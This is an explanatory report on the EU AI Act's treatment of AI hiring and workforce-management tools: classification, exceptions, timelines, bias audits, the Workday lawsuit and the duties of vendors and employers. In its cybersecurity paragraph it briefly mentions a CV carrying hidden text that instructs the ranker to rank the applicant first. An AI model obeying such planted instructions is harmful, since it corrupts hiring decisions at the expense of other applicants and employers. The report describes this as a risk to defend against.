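# Employment as a high-risk area under the EU AI Act

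## What the law covers and how a tool is classified

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act bans a few practices and allows high-risk AI systems only if the companies that make and use them meet set duties. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Point 4 covers employment, including tools that rank CVs, target job advertisements at chosen groups, assign shifts, score performance or close a self-employed tutor's account.

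Those duties depend on a company's role. According to the Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, the provider is generally the organisation that develops the technology or has it developed, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. In hiring, the provider is usually a software vendor and the deployer an employer, a recruitment agency or a platform. A vendor based outside the EU is also a provider if it sells in the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

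*Recital 57* of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, gives the reasons for listing employment as a high-risk area. AI at work can appreciably affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights as workers. It can continue old patterns of discrimination, for example against women, disabled people or certain age groups, and software that monitors workers can erode their privacy. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that hiring is the main way into the labour market, and that employers hold far more power and information than applicants.

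Most of the worked examples in this area come from those draft guidelines, which are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald nevertheless regards the guidelines as the best indication so far of how regulators will classify tools (*Employment Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a deadline of 2 February. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), it extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. There was no sign of one by early December. Anyone classifying a tool should check whether the final version has appeared, because the examples may have changed.

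### Recruitment and selection: point 4(a)

Point 4 of the AI Act's Annex III has two parts. Point 4(a) covers AI systems intended for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons". It names targeted job advertising, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The European Commission treats these as examples, so a tool can fall under 4(a) without matching any of them. The Commission reads recruitment as starting before any formal procedure, for instance when an agency searches a database for possible candidates, and lasting until there is a contract. Checks during onboarding can count too, if a provisional hire could still lose the job over them.

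Job advertisements are on the high-risk list because people cannot apply for a vacancy they never hear of. A system that targets job advertisements on social media by age, education and browsing patterns is high-risk. This category excludes campaigns that only present a company as a good employer, since they advertise no specific vacancy, and contextual placement, where every visitor to a suitable website can see the advertisement. It may also exclude targeting by a strict requirement of the job, such as a professional licence.

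A tool can meet the "analyse and filter" condition without doing both. Converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories is only preparation. The European Commission treats analysis as filtering once it produces suitability scores, or competence profiles on which the shortlist depends. Evaluation means any assessment of a candidate's suitability, merit or potential. It need not decide who gets the job, but it must have an appreciable influence on the choice.

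A small difference in what a tool does can determine whether it is high-risk. Software for writing job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter has already fixed the tasks and qualifications and the tool only writes them up. If the tool works out which qualifications the job needs, it is high-risk, because those requirements help determine which applicants succeed.

### Managing people at work: point 4(b)

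Point 4(b) applies once people have a working relationship. It first covers decisions that affect the terms of that relationship, such as pay. The European Commission's *Employment* page, an official online collection of examples, describes a high-risk system that a ride-hailing platform uses to adjust each driver's pay multiplier automatically, based on acceptance rates, passenger ratings and completion times.

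The law also covers promotion and termination, and termination has a wide meaning. On a tutoring platform in the same collection, tutors whose score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks in a row lose their account for a month, and they lose it permanently if the low ratings persist. This counts as termination, even if no one formally ends a contract, because the tutor can no longer give lessons on the platform.

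The rule on allocating tasks applies only where the allocation depends on a person's behaviour, traits or characteristics. Distributing work by availability or location therefore falls outside the rule, as the Data Protection Report notes, while using reliability metrics or responsiveness to customers brings a tool within it. A law firm that assigns client matters by a score based on billing hours, turnaround times and replies to emails is using a high-risk system.

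The last element is monitoring and evaluating performance and behaviour. The European Commission excludes systems that observe workers only incidentally. For example, it excludes a courier company's system that tracks parcels and alerts the employee in charge when a parcel strays from its route, because the aim is to correct the delivery and nobody is rating the employee.

Point 4 covers self-employed people as well as employees. Its title includes "access to self-employment", which the European Commission applies to freelancers, independent professionals and platform workers wherever AI affects their access to work. This also explains why 4(a) refers to selection as well as recruitment, since clients select freelancers rather than recruit them. A website that ranks self-employed tradespeople for consumers is therefore high-risk, even though no employer is involved. Software for comparing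 tenders falls outside point 4 as long as it assesses the proposals and does not, in effect, choose or exclude the person behind one. That distinction will often be hard to maintain when the bidder is a sole trader.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk duties were originally due on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for everything in Annex III. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026. The reasons given in its preamble are that technical standards and guidance were late, many national authorities were not yet in place, and keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification.

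Vendors had been waiting for official harmonised standards because a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reported that more than 110 EU-based businesses were also among those lobbying for a two-year pause.

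The Commission wanted to tie the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards. Parliament and the Council refused and set a fixed date, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). If the standards are late, the duties will therefore still start on that date unless the legislators postpone it again.

If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before 2 December 2027, the European Union also exempts later units from the high-risk duties until the design changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy an exempt CV ranker in 2028. How long the exemption lasts will depend on which software updates count as significant changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

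### Classifying a tool in order

**Is it an AI system?** Under the Act, an AI system works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission stresses that not all automated decision-making software meets this definition. A formula that adds up test scores makes no inferences, so it would fall outside the Act, though data protection law and the rules on platform work may still apply.

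Article 5 of the Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, and no safeguard makes them lawful. This ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the postponement did not affect it. Systems used for medical or safety reasons are exempt from the ban but are still high-risk, under the biometric heading of Annex III. Emotion recognition works from biometric data, which the European Commission says includes facial expressions, posture and typing rhythm. The content of typed text is not biometric data, so software that gauges mood from the wording of staff emails would fall outside the ban. It could easily be high-risk under point 4(b), however, if managers use it to evaluate people.

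**Does the system's intended purpose match point 4 of Annex III?** The intended purpose is the use for which the provider designed and describes the system, as shown by evidence such as the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not override advertising that shows recruiters using the system to sort applicants.

If the provider of a general-purpose chatbot presents it as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission counts those uses as part of the chatbot's purpose. If the provider clearly excludes them, a personnel department that sets up the chatbot to sift CVs changes its purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, with much heavier duties than a deployer has. The Data Protection Report warns that this can happen by accident and advises employers to put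 technical controls in place to prevent it.

**Does an exception apply?** Article 6(3) exempts four kinds of minor task from the high-risk class. A tool needs to fit only one of them, but the European Commission reads all four narrowly. The examples below come from the Commission.

| Article 6(3) exception | Exempt example | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Checking a candidate's bar membership against the official register | Scoring, ranking, or marking material as more or less useful |
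| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Polishing a promotion report after the manager has set the rating | Producing a materially different result |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions | Auditing old hiring decisions on anonymised data | Proposing a new assessment, or replacing the old one without proper human review |
| (d) Preparatory task | Compiling attendance records that staff entered themselves | Recommending an outcome in an individual case |

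If several components together have a material influence on a decision about a person, they count as one system, and a harmless component does not qualify for an exception on its own.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify for an exception. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person. AI processing is always automated, and tools used on applicants or staff nearly always process personal data, so whether a tool profiles people usually depends on whether it evaluates them. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting their performance or reliability is.

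A system can lose an exception by profiling someone other than the applicant. The European Commission gives the example of a system that looks for deviations from a company's usual hiring decisions and, in doing so, assesses the recruiters' personal characteristics. Because this is profiling of the recruiters, the exception for detecting patterns does not apply. McCann FitzGerald concludes that the profiling rule removes a substantial share of personnel software from the exceptions. This seems right, since most such software is designed to assess people.

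A provider that relies on an exception must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market. The assessment must describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system falls under Annex III, which exception applies and why, and why the system does no profiling. Authorities can ask for the assessment at any time, and they can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

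The provider must also register the exempted system in an EU database. The European Union kept this duty in 2026 but shortened the form, deleting the summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of countries where the system is on sale. An employer can still see in the database which exception the provider claims, but will have to ask the provider for the reasoning.

### Similar tools, different classes

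In its examples, the European Commission classifies a tool that ranks CVs as high-risk but exempts one that files them. The ranking tool compares CVs with a job description or past hiring data and produces scores, a top five, or labels such as "high fit". The filing tool recognises the information in each CV and arranges it in an internal database that recruiters can search. The Commission exempts the filing tool because it performs a narrow procedural task. That exception is in point (a) of Article 6(3), although the Commission cites point (d). A provider relying on the exception has to name it correctly in its own assessment.

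The example does not analyse whether the filing tool profiles people, and it should. The tool processes personal data automatically, which meets two of the three elements of profiling. The third is evaluating a person. If the tool only copies out that someone has a law degree and five years' experience, it evaluates nothing and the exception holds. A search that returns every CV containing a given word is still retrieval, but one that puts the "best" matches first, or infers how senior or skilled someone is, evaluates people and makes the tool high-risk. The European Commission classes as high-risk a similar tool that searches an agency's own CV database by preset criteria and generates a shortlist. Vendors often add ranking to a search function as a convenience, and here it would change the product's legal class.

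The next pair of examples concerns the allocation of work. A retail or logistics company uses a scheduler that ranks workers for each shift by punctuality, missed shifts, ratings and how often they accept offers. The highest-ranked workers get the most important shifts. Lower-ranked workers may get fewer hours, lower variable pay and less predictable schedules, and anyone who declines a "priority offer" drops further in the ranking. This system is high-risk under 4(b). A food delivery platform tells its couriers where it expects high demand, based on weather, traffic and past orders. Couriers can ignore the tips without penalty, the platform keeps no record of who followed them, and access to later jobs stays the same. The European Commission places this system outside 4(b). That classification would be hard to defend if the platform began to log couriers' responses and use them to assign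 orders.

Matching tools with the same function can be classified differently. An employment agency's system that compares CVs with vacancies, ranks candidates for each post and suggests openings to jobseekers is high-risk, because it affects whom the agency refers and which jobs people see. A system that a candidate uses to rank vacancies against their own skills makes much the same comparison but falls outside 4(a). The European Commission's reason is that the candidate starts and manages the process and is the only one who sees the result. A job board that ranks vacancies for its users while employers pay for prominence fits neither description well, and its provider would also have to consider the rules on targeted advertising.

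### A human who makes the final decision

The CV ranker described above is high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it. For the European Commission, whether a tool falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which doesn't change when a person makes the final decision. Vendors often say that their product only advises and that a person decides, but this doesn't affect its classification. Human oversight is one of the duties that high-risk systems must meet, so it could hardly exempt a system from those duties.

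The European Commission accepts only the four exceptions listed in Article 6(3), with no separate test of how much risk a tool poses, and it does not regard a recommendation on an individual case as preparatory. This leaves little room for a vendor, who could argue that the article is meant for systems that do not materially influence decisions and that a ranking nobody has to follow has no such influence. The Court of Justice might one day take a more generous view, but the facts of mass recruitment support the strict one. In one of the Commission's examples, a background-check tool labels applicants "high risk", and employers with many applications may drop those people before anyone opens their file, even though the process formally includes human review.

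Human involvement can still help show that a tool's task is minor. If a manager finishes a promotion report, including the rating, and then uses software to tidy the language, the manager has made the decision alone. The exception does not apply if the software suggests the rating first and the manager then approves it.

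## Testing a hiring tool for discrimination

Amazon built and then abandoned the best-known hiring tool to repeat old patterns of discrimination. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, drawing on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon wrote programs that reviewed CVs and gave each applicant one to five stars. The team trained the programs on CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015, Amazon knew that the tool was scoring men and women differently for software development and other technical jobs.

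The tool marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Goodman's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, says it also marked down graduates of certain women's colleges, which presumably few of Amazon's existing engineers had attended. Amazon edited the programs to treat such terms as neutral. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* reports that the company still could not be sure the tool wouldn't find other ways to discriminate, and had given up on it by early 2017. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The case is therefore good evidence of how a tool becomes biased, but it doesn't show that any particular woman lost a job.

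A screening model learns from examples of good candidates, which employers usually take from their own past hiring decisions. Those decisions serve as labels, the "right answers" that the model learns to reproduce. If a company has mostly hired men, features common on men's CVs will tend to occur with good labels. Deleting applicants' sex from the data makes this bias harder to measure and doesn't solve the problem, because a college, a sport or a career break can stand in for sex. Neutralising the word "women's" removes only one of these stand-ins, and nobody can list them all in advance.

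### Experiments with invented CVs

Economists have long tested employers by sending them pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They used about 6,000 American entry-level vacancies and 24,024 pairs of candidates, with a typically Black name and a typically white name in each pair. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview.

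The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted white names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. An earlier field experiment had found a gap of 1.6 points among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. The 2023 model also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models in the gender test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. That reversal does not remove a vendor's legal risk, since equality law protects men too. The results also differed between models from the same company, so a test of one version is weak evidence about the next.

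Newer models show even less bias of this kind. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated candidates one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant gap after correction for the number of tests. The order of candidates mattered about as much as any demographic trait, and whoever came first had an advantage.

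Vohra and Ravikiran also found a weakness in the usual way of testing. When the models were given four identical CVs under names that suggested different races, they always ranked them equal. Asked afterwards what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked CVs equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. But a test that always ends in a tie can't reveal a preference either, so a vendor's clean result from one is very weak evidence that its tool doesn't discriminate.

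*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite result from the two audits described above. It tested six models that anyone can download, varying the wording of the job advertisement. Assertive wording lowered the models' scores for women, and wording that hinted at exclusion lowered them much more sharply for non-white candidates. The main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's sex or race. The other two audits signalled these traits only through names, which may explain much of the disagreement. This is a reason for employers to keep answers from a diversity questionnaire out of the tool's input and store them separately for testing.

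These experiments can isolate the effect of a name by keeping everything else the same, but they cannot show how a commercial product behaves, since the vendor adds its own instructions, cut-off scores and data. They also rely on American names and mostly on American categories. A test for a German or Spanish employer would need names and traits that matter in that country.

### Evidence from real hiring

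The largest body of evidence from real applications concerns pymetrics, a vendor whose clients ask applicants to play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The labels again came from the existing workforce, but pymetrics gave the models no names or colleges and tried to remove bias from each one.

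Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an impact ratio of 0.90, above the American warning threshold of 0.8. But among individual positions with enough data, 10.6% had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants and a gap that was statistically significant even after correction for the number of tests. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to these positions.

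An employer should ask a vendor for results on the employer's own vacancies, because a good average across all customers can hide bad results for some of them. The pymetrics figures are limited because only 40% of applicants stated their race, and the data cover the models' recommendations, not employers' hiring decisions. However, employers typically rejected applicants the models did not recommend.

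Testing should also compare a tool with whatever it replaces. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than those the AI produced alone, and more deliberation made the lists fairer. The study covers only one platform, and recruiters elsewhere may do worse, but a vendor can't assume that its tool is less biased than the people it replaces.

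### Who sees the advertisement

Discrimination can begin before anyone applies for a job. Between 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness placed advertisements for real jobs on Facebook in several countries. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for typically male jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher. Meta, which owns Facebook, does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. Its algorithm, which learned from users' clicks, determined who saw the advertisements.

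On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that this was prohibited indirect discrimination. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the experiment was enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to disprove and could not. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to correct it. The decision is not legally binding, but a court that later heard the case would have to consider it, according to experts who spoke to Dotto for *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

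France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025 and gave Meta three months to report on its remedies. Meta rejected the decision, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. Both bodies applied existing equality law, which still prohibits discrimination even though the AI Act's high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027.

### Mobley v. Workday

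An American lawsuit shows how hard it can be to prove discrimination years later. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). One of the disputed tools compares an applicant's skills with the vacancy and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to a court order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

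The judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. She allowed the claim that its tools have a disproportionate effect on protected groups, which is close to what EU law calls indirect discrimination. On 22 June 2026 she also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Workday denies all the claims and says its tools assess only qualifications and its customers make the decisions.

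In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to let them sue on behalf of all affected applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged contain no ages.

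Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched on the disputed features as from 112 that had. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. On those figures, over nine in ten applications led to no offer, so people who sue over rejections would report them from both groups of employers whether or not the features discriminate. A proper comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants in each group.

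The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the tools discriminate, but European employers can already learn from the case. For every vacancy, they should record the version of the tool used, each applicant's score and whether the applicant advanced. They should also be able to link these records to the traits they want to test.

### Calculating the impact ratio

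Suppose that 200 men and 100 women apply for a job and a tool shortlists 60 of the men and 18 of the women. The selection rates are 30% for men and 18% for women. The impact ratio is 18% divided by 30%, or 0.60.

The next step is to check whether chance could explain the gap. The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. The selection rate for both groups together is 78 out of 300, or 0.26, so the standard error is √(0.26 × 0.74 × (1/200 + 1/100)), or about 0.054. The actual difference of 0.12 is about 2.2 standard errors, which is above the 1.96 at which statisticians conventionally call a result significant. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap of this size would turn up in only about one in 40 tests.

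| Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 (30%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 0.60 | 2.2 |
| 6 of 20 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 2,700 of 10,000 (27%) | 0.90 | 4.7 |

The ratio in the second row proves little, even though it looks almost as bad as the one in the first, because the two rates would be equal if the tool had shortlisted one more woman. Chance can hardly explain the gap in the third row, although the ratio there looks harmless. At the men's rate, about 300 more women would have been shortlisted.

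### The American threshold and EU law

The threshold of 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule, comes from guidance by the US authorities. Bommasani and colleagues describe it as a standard used with a test of statistical significance to decide which differences deserve investigation. Its official role has shrunk even in the United States, where President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using the theory of disproportionate effect in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private lawsuits such as Mobley's continue.

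EU law sets no such number. Under its equality directives, an apparently neutral criterion or practice is discriminatory if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage, whether or not the employer intended this, unless the employer shows that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice held that even a fairly small gap can be evidence of discrimination if it persists over a long period. An employer with the figures in the third row could not defend itself just by showing that 0.90 is more than 0.8.

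As in the Dutch case against Meta, the applicant must first present facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. The figures in the first row could well be enough to suggest discrimination. The employer would then have to show that the score measures something the job requires and that a less harmful method would not have worked. Blaming the vendor will not help much, since the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights holds the employer responsible when its recruitment software discriminates.

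### What the ratio does not show

The calculation starts with the people who applied. If an algorithm showed the vacancy mainly to men, the few women who found it may still pass at the same rate as the men, making the ratio of their pass rates 1.0. An employer should also ask the advertising platform who saw the vacancy, and compare the applicants with the people qualified for the job. It should then calculate the ratio for each later stage, up to the final hire. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, also distinguishes testing a tool from testing the hiring process around it.

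Small groups are harder to test. Most employers will never have 100 applicants from one ethnic minority for a single post. They can combine results from similar vacancies that used the same version of the tool, but the pymetrics data show that combining very different jobs can hide a problem. When the numbers stay small, paired CVs are a better test. The employer takes realistic CVs of varying quality and changes one trait at a time, such as a name or a two-year gap in employment. It should also change the order of the candidates and include a deliberately biased set of scores to check that the test can detect bias. The employer should test again for each new version of the model.

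Testing each trait separately can also miss differences between combinations of traits. For example, a tool might shortlist 40 of 100 younger men, 20 of 100 older men, 20 of 100 younger women and 40 of 100 older women. Men and women both have a rate of 30%, and so do younger and older applicants, so both ratios are 1.0. Yet younger women are half as likely to be shortlisted as younger men. Testing combinations reveals this, but the groups are smaller, so the results are less certain.

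A good ratio also does not show that the tool can recognise a good worker. A tool that picked names at random would pass every test in this section. Amazon's tool was biased, and according to Dastin it also returned results almost at random before the company shut the project down. Employers should therefore compare scores with later performance, though a manager's rating can carry the same bias as an old hiring decision. This also matters under EU law, because a score that does not predict good work can hardly be a necessary way to choose between applicants.

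A single employer cannot measure whether a hiring tool also rejects the same people at other employers. When many employers buy from the same vendor, one tool's mistake can affect a person's applications to several of them. Bommasani and colleagues found that, among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, more than chance would predict.

### Using sensitive data to look for bias

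Calculating these ratios requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. The ordinary rules of the GDPR apply to data on sex and age. Ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation are "special categories" of data, which the GDPR forbids organisations to process unless a specific exception applies.

The AI Act originally contained such an exception only for providers of high-risk AI systems who needed the data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI widened it in July 2026 to cover deployers and systems outside the high-risk class. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the processing must still be strictly necessary, and the organisation must first consider whether synthetic or non-sensitive data would do. It must also replace names with codes, control who has access, limit any sharing and delete the data in good time.

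An employer that suspects ethnic bias should begin with pairs of invented CVs, which contain nobody's personal data. If these reveal the bias, the employer will struggle to argue that it also needs to know its applicants' ethnic origin. If they reveal no bias but the shortlists still look skewed, the case for collecting real data is much stronger, since invented CVs cannot show what happens to actual applicants. The employer should write down this reasoning before it collects any real data. Applicants may decline to state their ethnic origin, and those who do state it may differ from the rest.

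The amendment permits this kind of testing without requiring it. But an employer that has never tested its tool will have little to offer in its defence once an applicant establishes a presumption of discrimination.

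## What vendors and employers must do

Suppose a retail chain buys an AI system in 2028 to rank CVs for sales jobs, and a year later starts using it to choose supervisors from its own staff. The vendor is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The vendor launched the system after 2 December 2027, so the high-risk duties apply in full. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the wording of those duties as amended in July 2026.

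### Building the ranker

The vendor must begin with risk management and continue it for as long as the system is in use. Under Article 9 it must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design where it can, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One risk is that the ranker marks people down for a career break. The vendor must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter who opens only the first ten CVs, or a customer who runs the ranker on its own employees. Because shops hire many teenagers, the vendor must also consider the effect on people under 18. Before the sale it must test the system against measures and thresholds that it fixed in advance.

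Article 10 requires the data that the vendor uses to train and test the model to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must also suit the setting in which customers will use the system. The CVs of American engineers, for example, are a poor basis for ranking applicants to shops in Portugal. The vendor must also examine its assumptions about what the data measure. A vendor that trains its model on past hiring decisions is assuming that employers hired the best applicants. The vendor must also look for bias and correct it, which is optional for the retailer.

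The vendor must prepare the technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it available to the authorities for ten years. The documentation has to show how the system meets each requirement. Small firms may use a simplified form, and since July 2026 "small mid-caps" may too. Orrick describes these as larger firms with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The retailer has no general right to see the documentation, so what it learns about the ranker depends on the instructions and the contract.

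The ranker must also record events automatically. The Act lists the events to record for remote biometric identification but not for hiring tools, so the vendor must work out what to record to make a ranking traceable. The record would include at least the vacancy, the model version, the score and any change a recruiter made.

Article 13 requires the instructions to include the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, known sources of risk and the measures for human oversight. A recruiter needs to know whether a score of 80 means "twice as suitable" as 40 or only a higher place in the list, and whether the ranking gets worse with scanned CVs or foreign qualifications. The vendor has to report how the system performs for particular groups only "when appropriate". A vendor with poor results for older applicants might decide that reporting them isn't appropriate, so the employer should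 make these figures a condition of the purchase.

Article 14 requires the vendor to design the ranker so that a person can oversee it effectively. Recruiters must be able to understand its limits, interpret a score, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A ranker that hid everyone below a cut-off score would be hard to defend, because recruiters would not see those rejections and so could not correct them. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only in remote biometric identification, so one recruiter is enough to confirm a ranking.

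The last design requirement is an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets no figure, but the vendor must declare its own in the instructions. Accuracy is hard to measure for a CV ranker, because agreement with recruiters' past choices shows only that the model copies them, and employers know the later performance only of the people they hired. Cybersecurity covers inputs designed to mislead the model, such as an instruction to rank the applicant first, hidden in a CV as invisible text. If the ranker keeps learning after the sale, the vendor must also prevent its biased rankings from influencing later ones.

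### Certifying it and watching it afterwards

Under Article 43, the vendor itself assesses whether an employment system meets the Act's requirements, and no outside body checks this before the sale. The vendor then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking, and registers itself and the system in the public EU database. The CE marking on a CV ranker is therefore the vendor's own assurance, although signing the declaration makes the vendor legally responsible for it. The European Commission can later require outside assessment of employment systems. A vendor based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

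The vendor also needs a quality management system, which means written procedures for design, testing, data and record-keeping, with named responsibilities for managers and staff. A small company can use simpler procedures, but it must reach the same level of protection.

Authorities can check the ranker once it is on the market. They can demand its documentation and training data, and its source code if they need it and other tests have not been enough. Anyone who suspects a breach, including a rejected applicant, may complain to them.

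The vendor must also monitor the system after the sale, using data from its customers and other sources. The original Act called for a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The amended text replaces the template with guidance due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin. A vendor that has reason to believe the ranker breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must tell its customers.

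Vendors must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a ranker that discriminates could well cause one. The vendor must report the incident as soon as it establishes a likely link with the system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit falls to two days for a "widespread infringement", which might include harm a ranker causes to applicants in several EU countries.

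### The retailer's part

The retailer's duties are lighter, and most are in Article 26. They also apply to a company headquartered in London or Chicago if it uses the ranker's output in the EU (Faegre Drinker, *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, 2026).

Employers have had a duty concerning their staff's AI literacy since February 2025, whatever the risk class of the tool. In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing this duty, according to Cuatrecasas, but Parliament insisted on keeping it in a softer form. Employers must now take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use AI for them, such as recruiters, but do not have to guarantee that any of them reaches a particular level.

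From December 2027 the retailer must follow the ranker's instructions for use and appoint people to oversee it who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is probably the hardest to provide. A shop manager who has to justify to head office every departure from the ranking, for example, has very little authority to overrule it.

The retailer must also ensure that the data it puts in are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. For hiring, these data are mainly the CVs and the job description. An old description that still requires a driving licence for a job at the till would distort every ranking. For promotions, the retailer may want to add punctuality records or how often people accept extra shifts. Faegre Drinker advises employers to remove such behavioural proxies from monitoring and task-allocation tools where possible, and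 otherwise to add human review and bias testing. The same advice makes sense for promotions.

While the ranker is in use, the retailer must monitor it and report problems to the vendor. If the retailer has reason to think the ranker endangers people's fundamental rights even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must stop using it and inform the authorities and either the vendor or the distributor. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. That is a short time for a company that may have to defend itself against a discrimination claim, as the long dispute over Workday's records shows, so the retailer should keep them longer if data protection law allows it.

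In employment, only public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written study of who might be harmed and what the organisation will do about it. A private retailer does not have to do one, but it may still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. If so, it must use the vendor's instructions to prepare it.

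### Can overseers correct a biased ranking?

The Act relies heavily on the overseer, but it sets no minimum time for reviewing an application and no test of whether the review works. In real hiring, employers typically rejected the applicants whom pymetrics did not recommend, which gives reason to doubt that it does. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* found that deliberation made lists fairer, which suggests that time matters. Neither study tested recruiters working under the Act's oversight rules.

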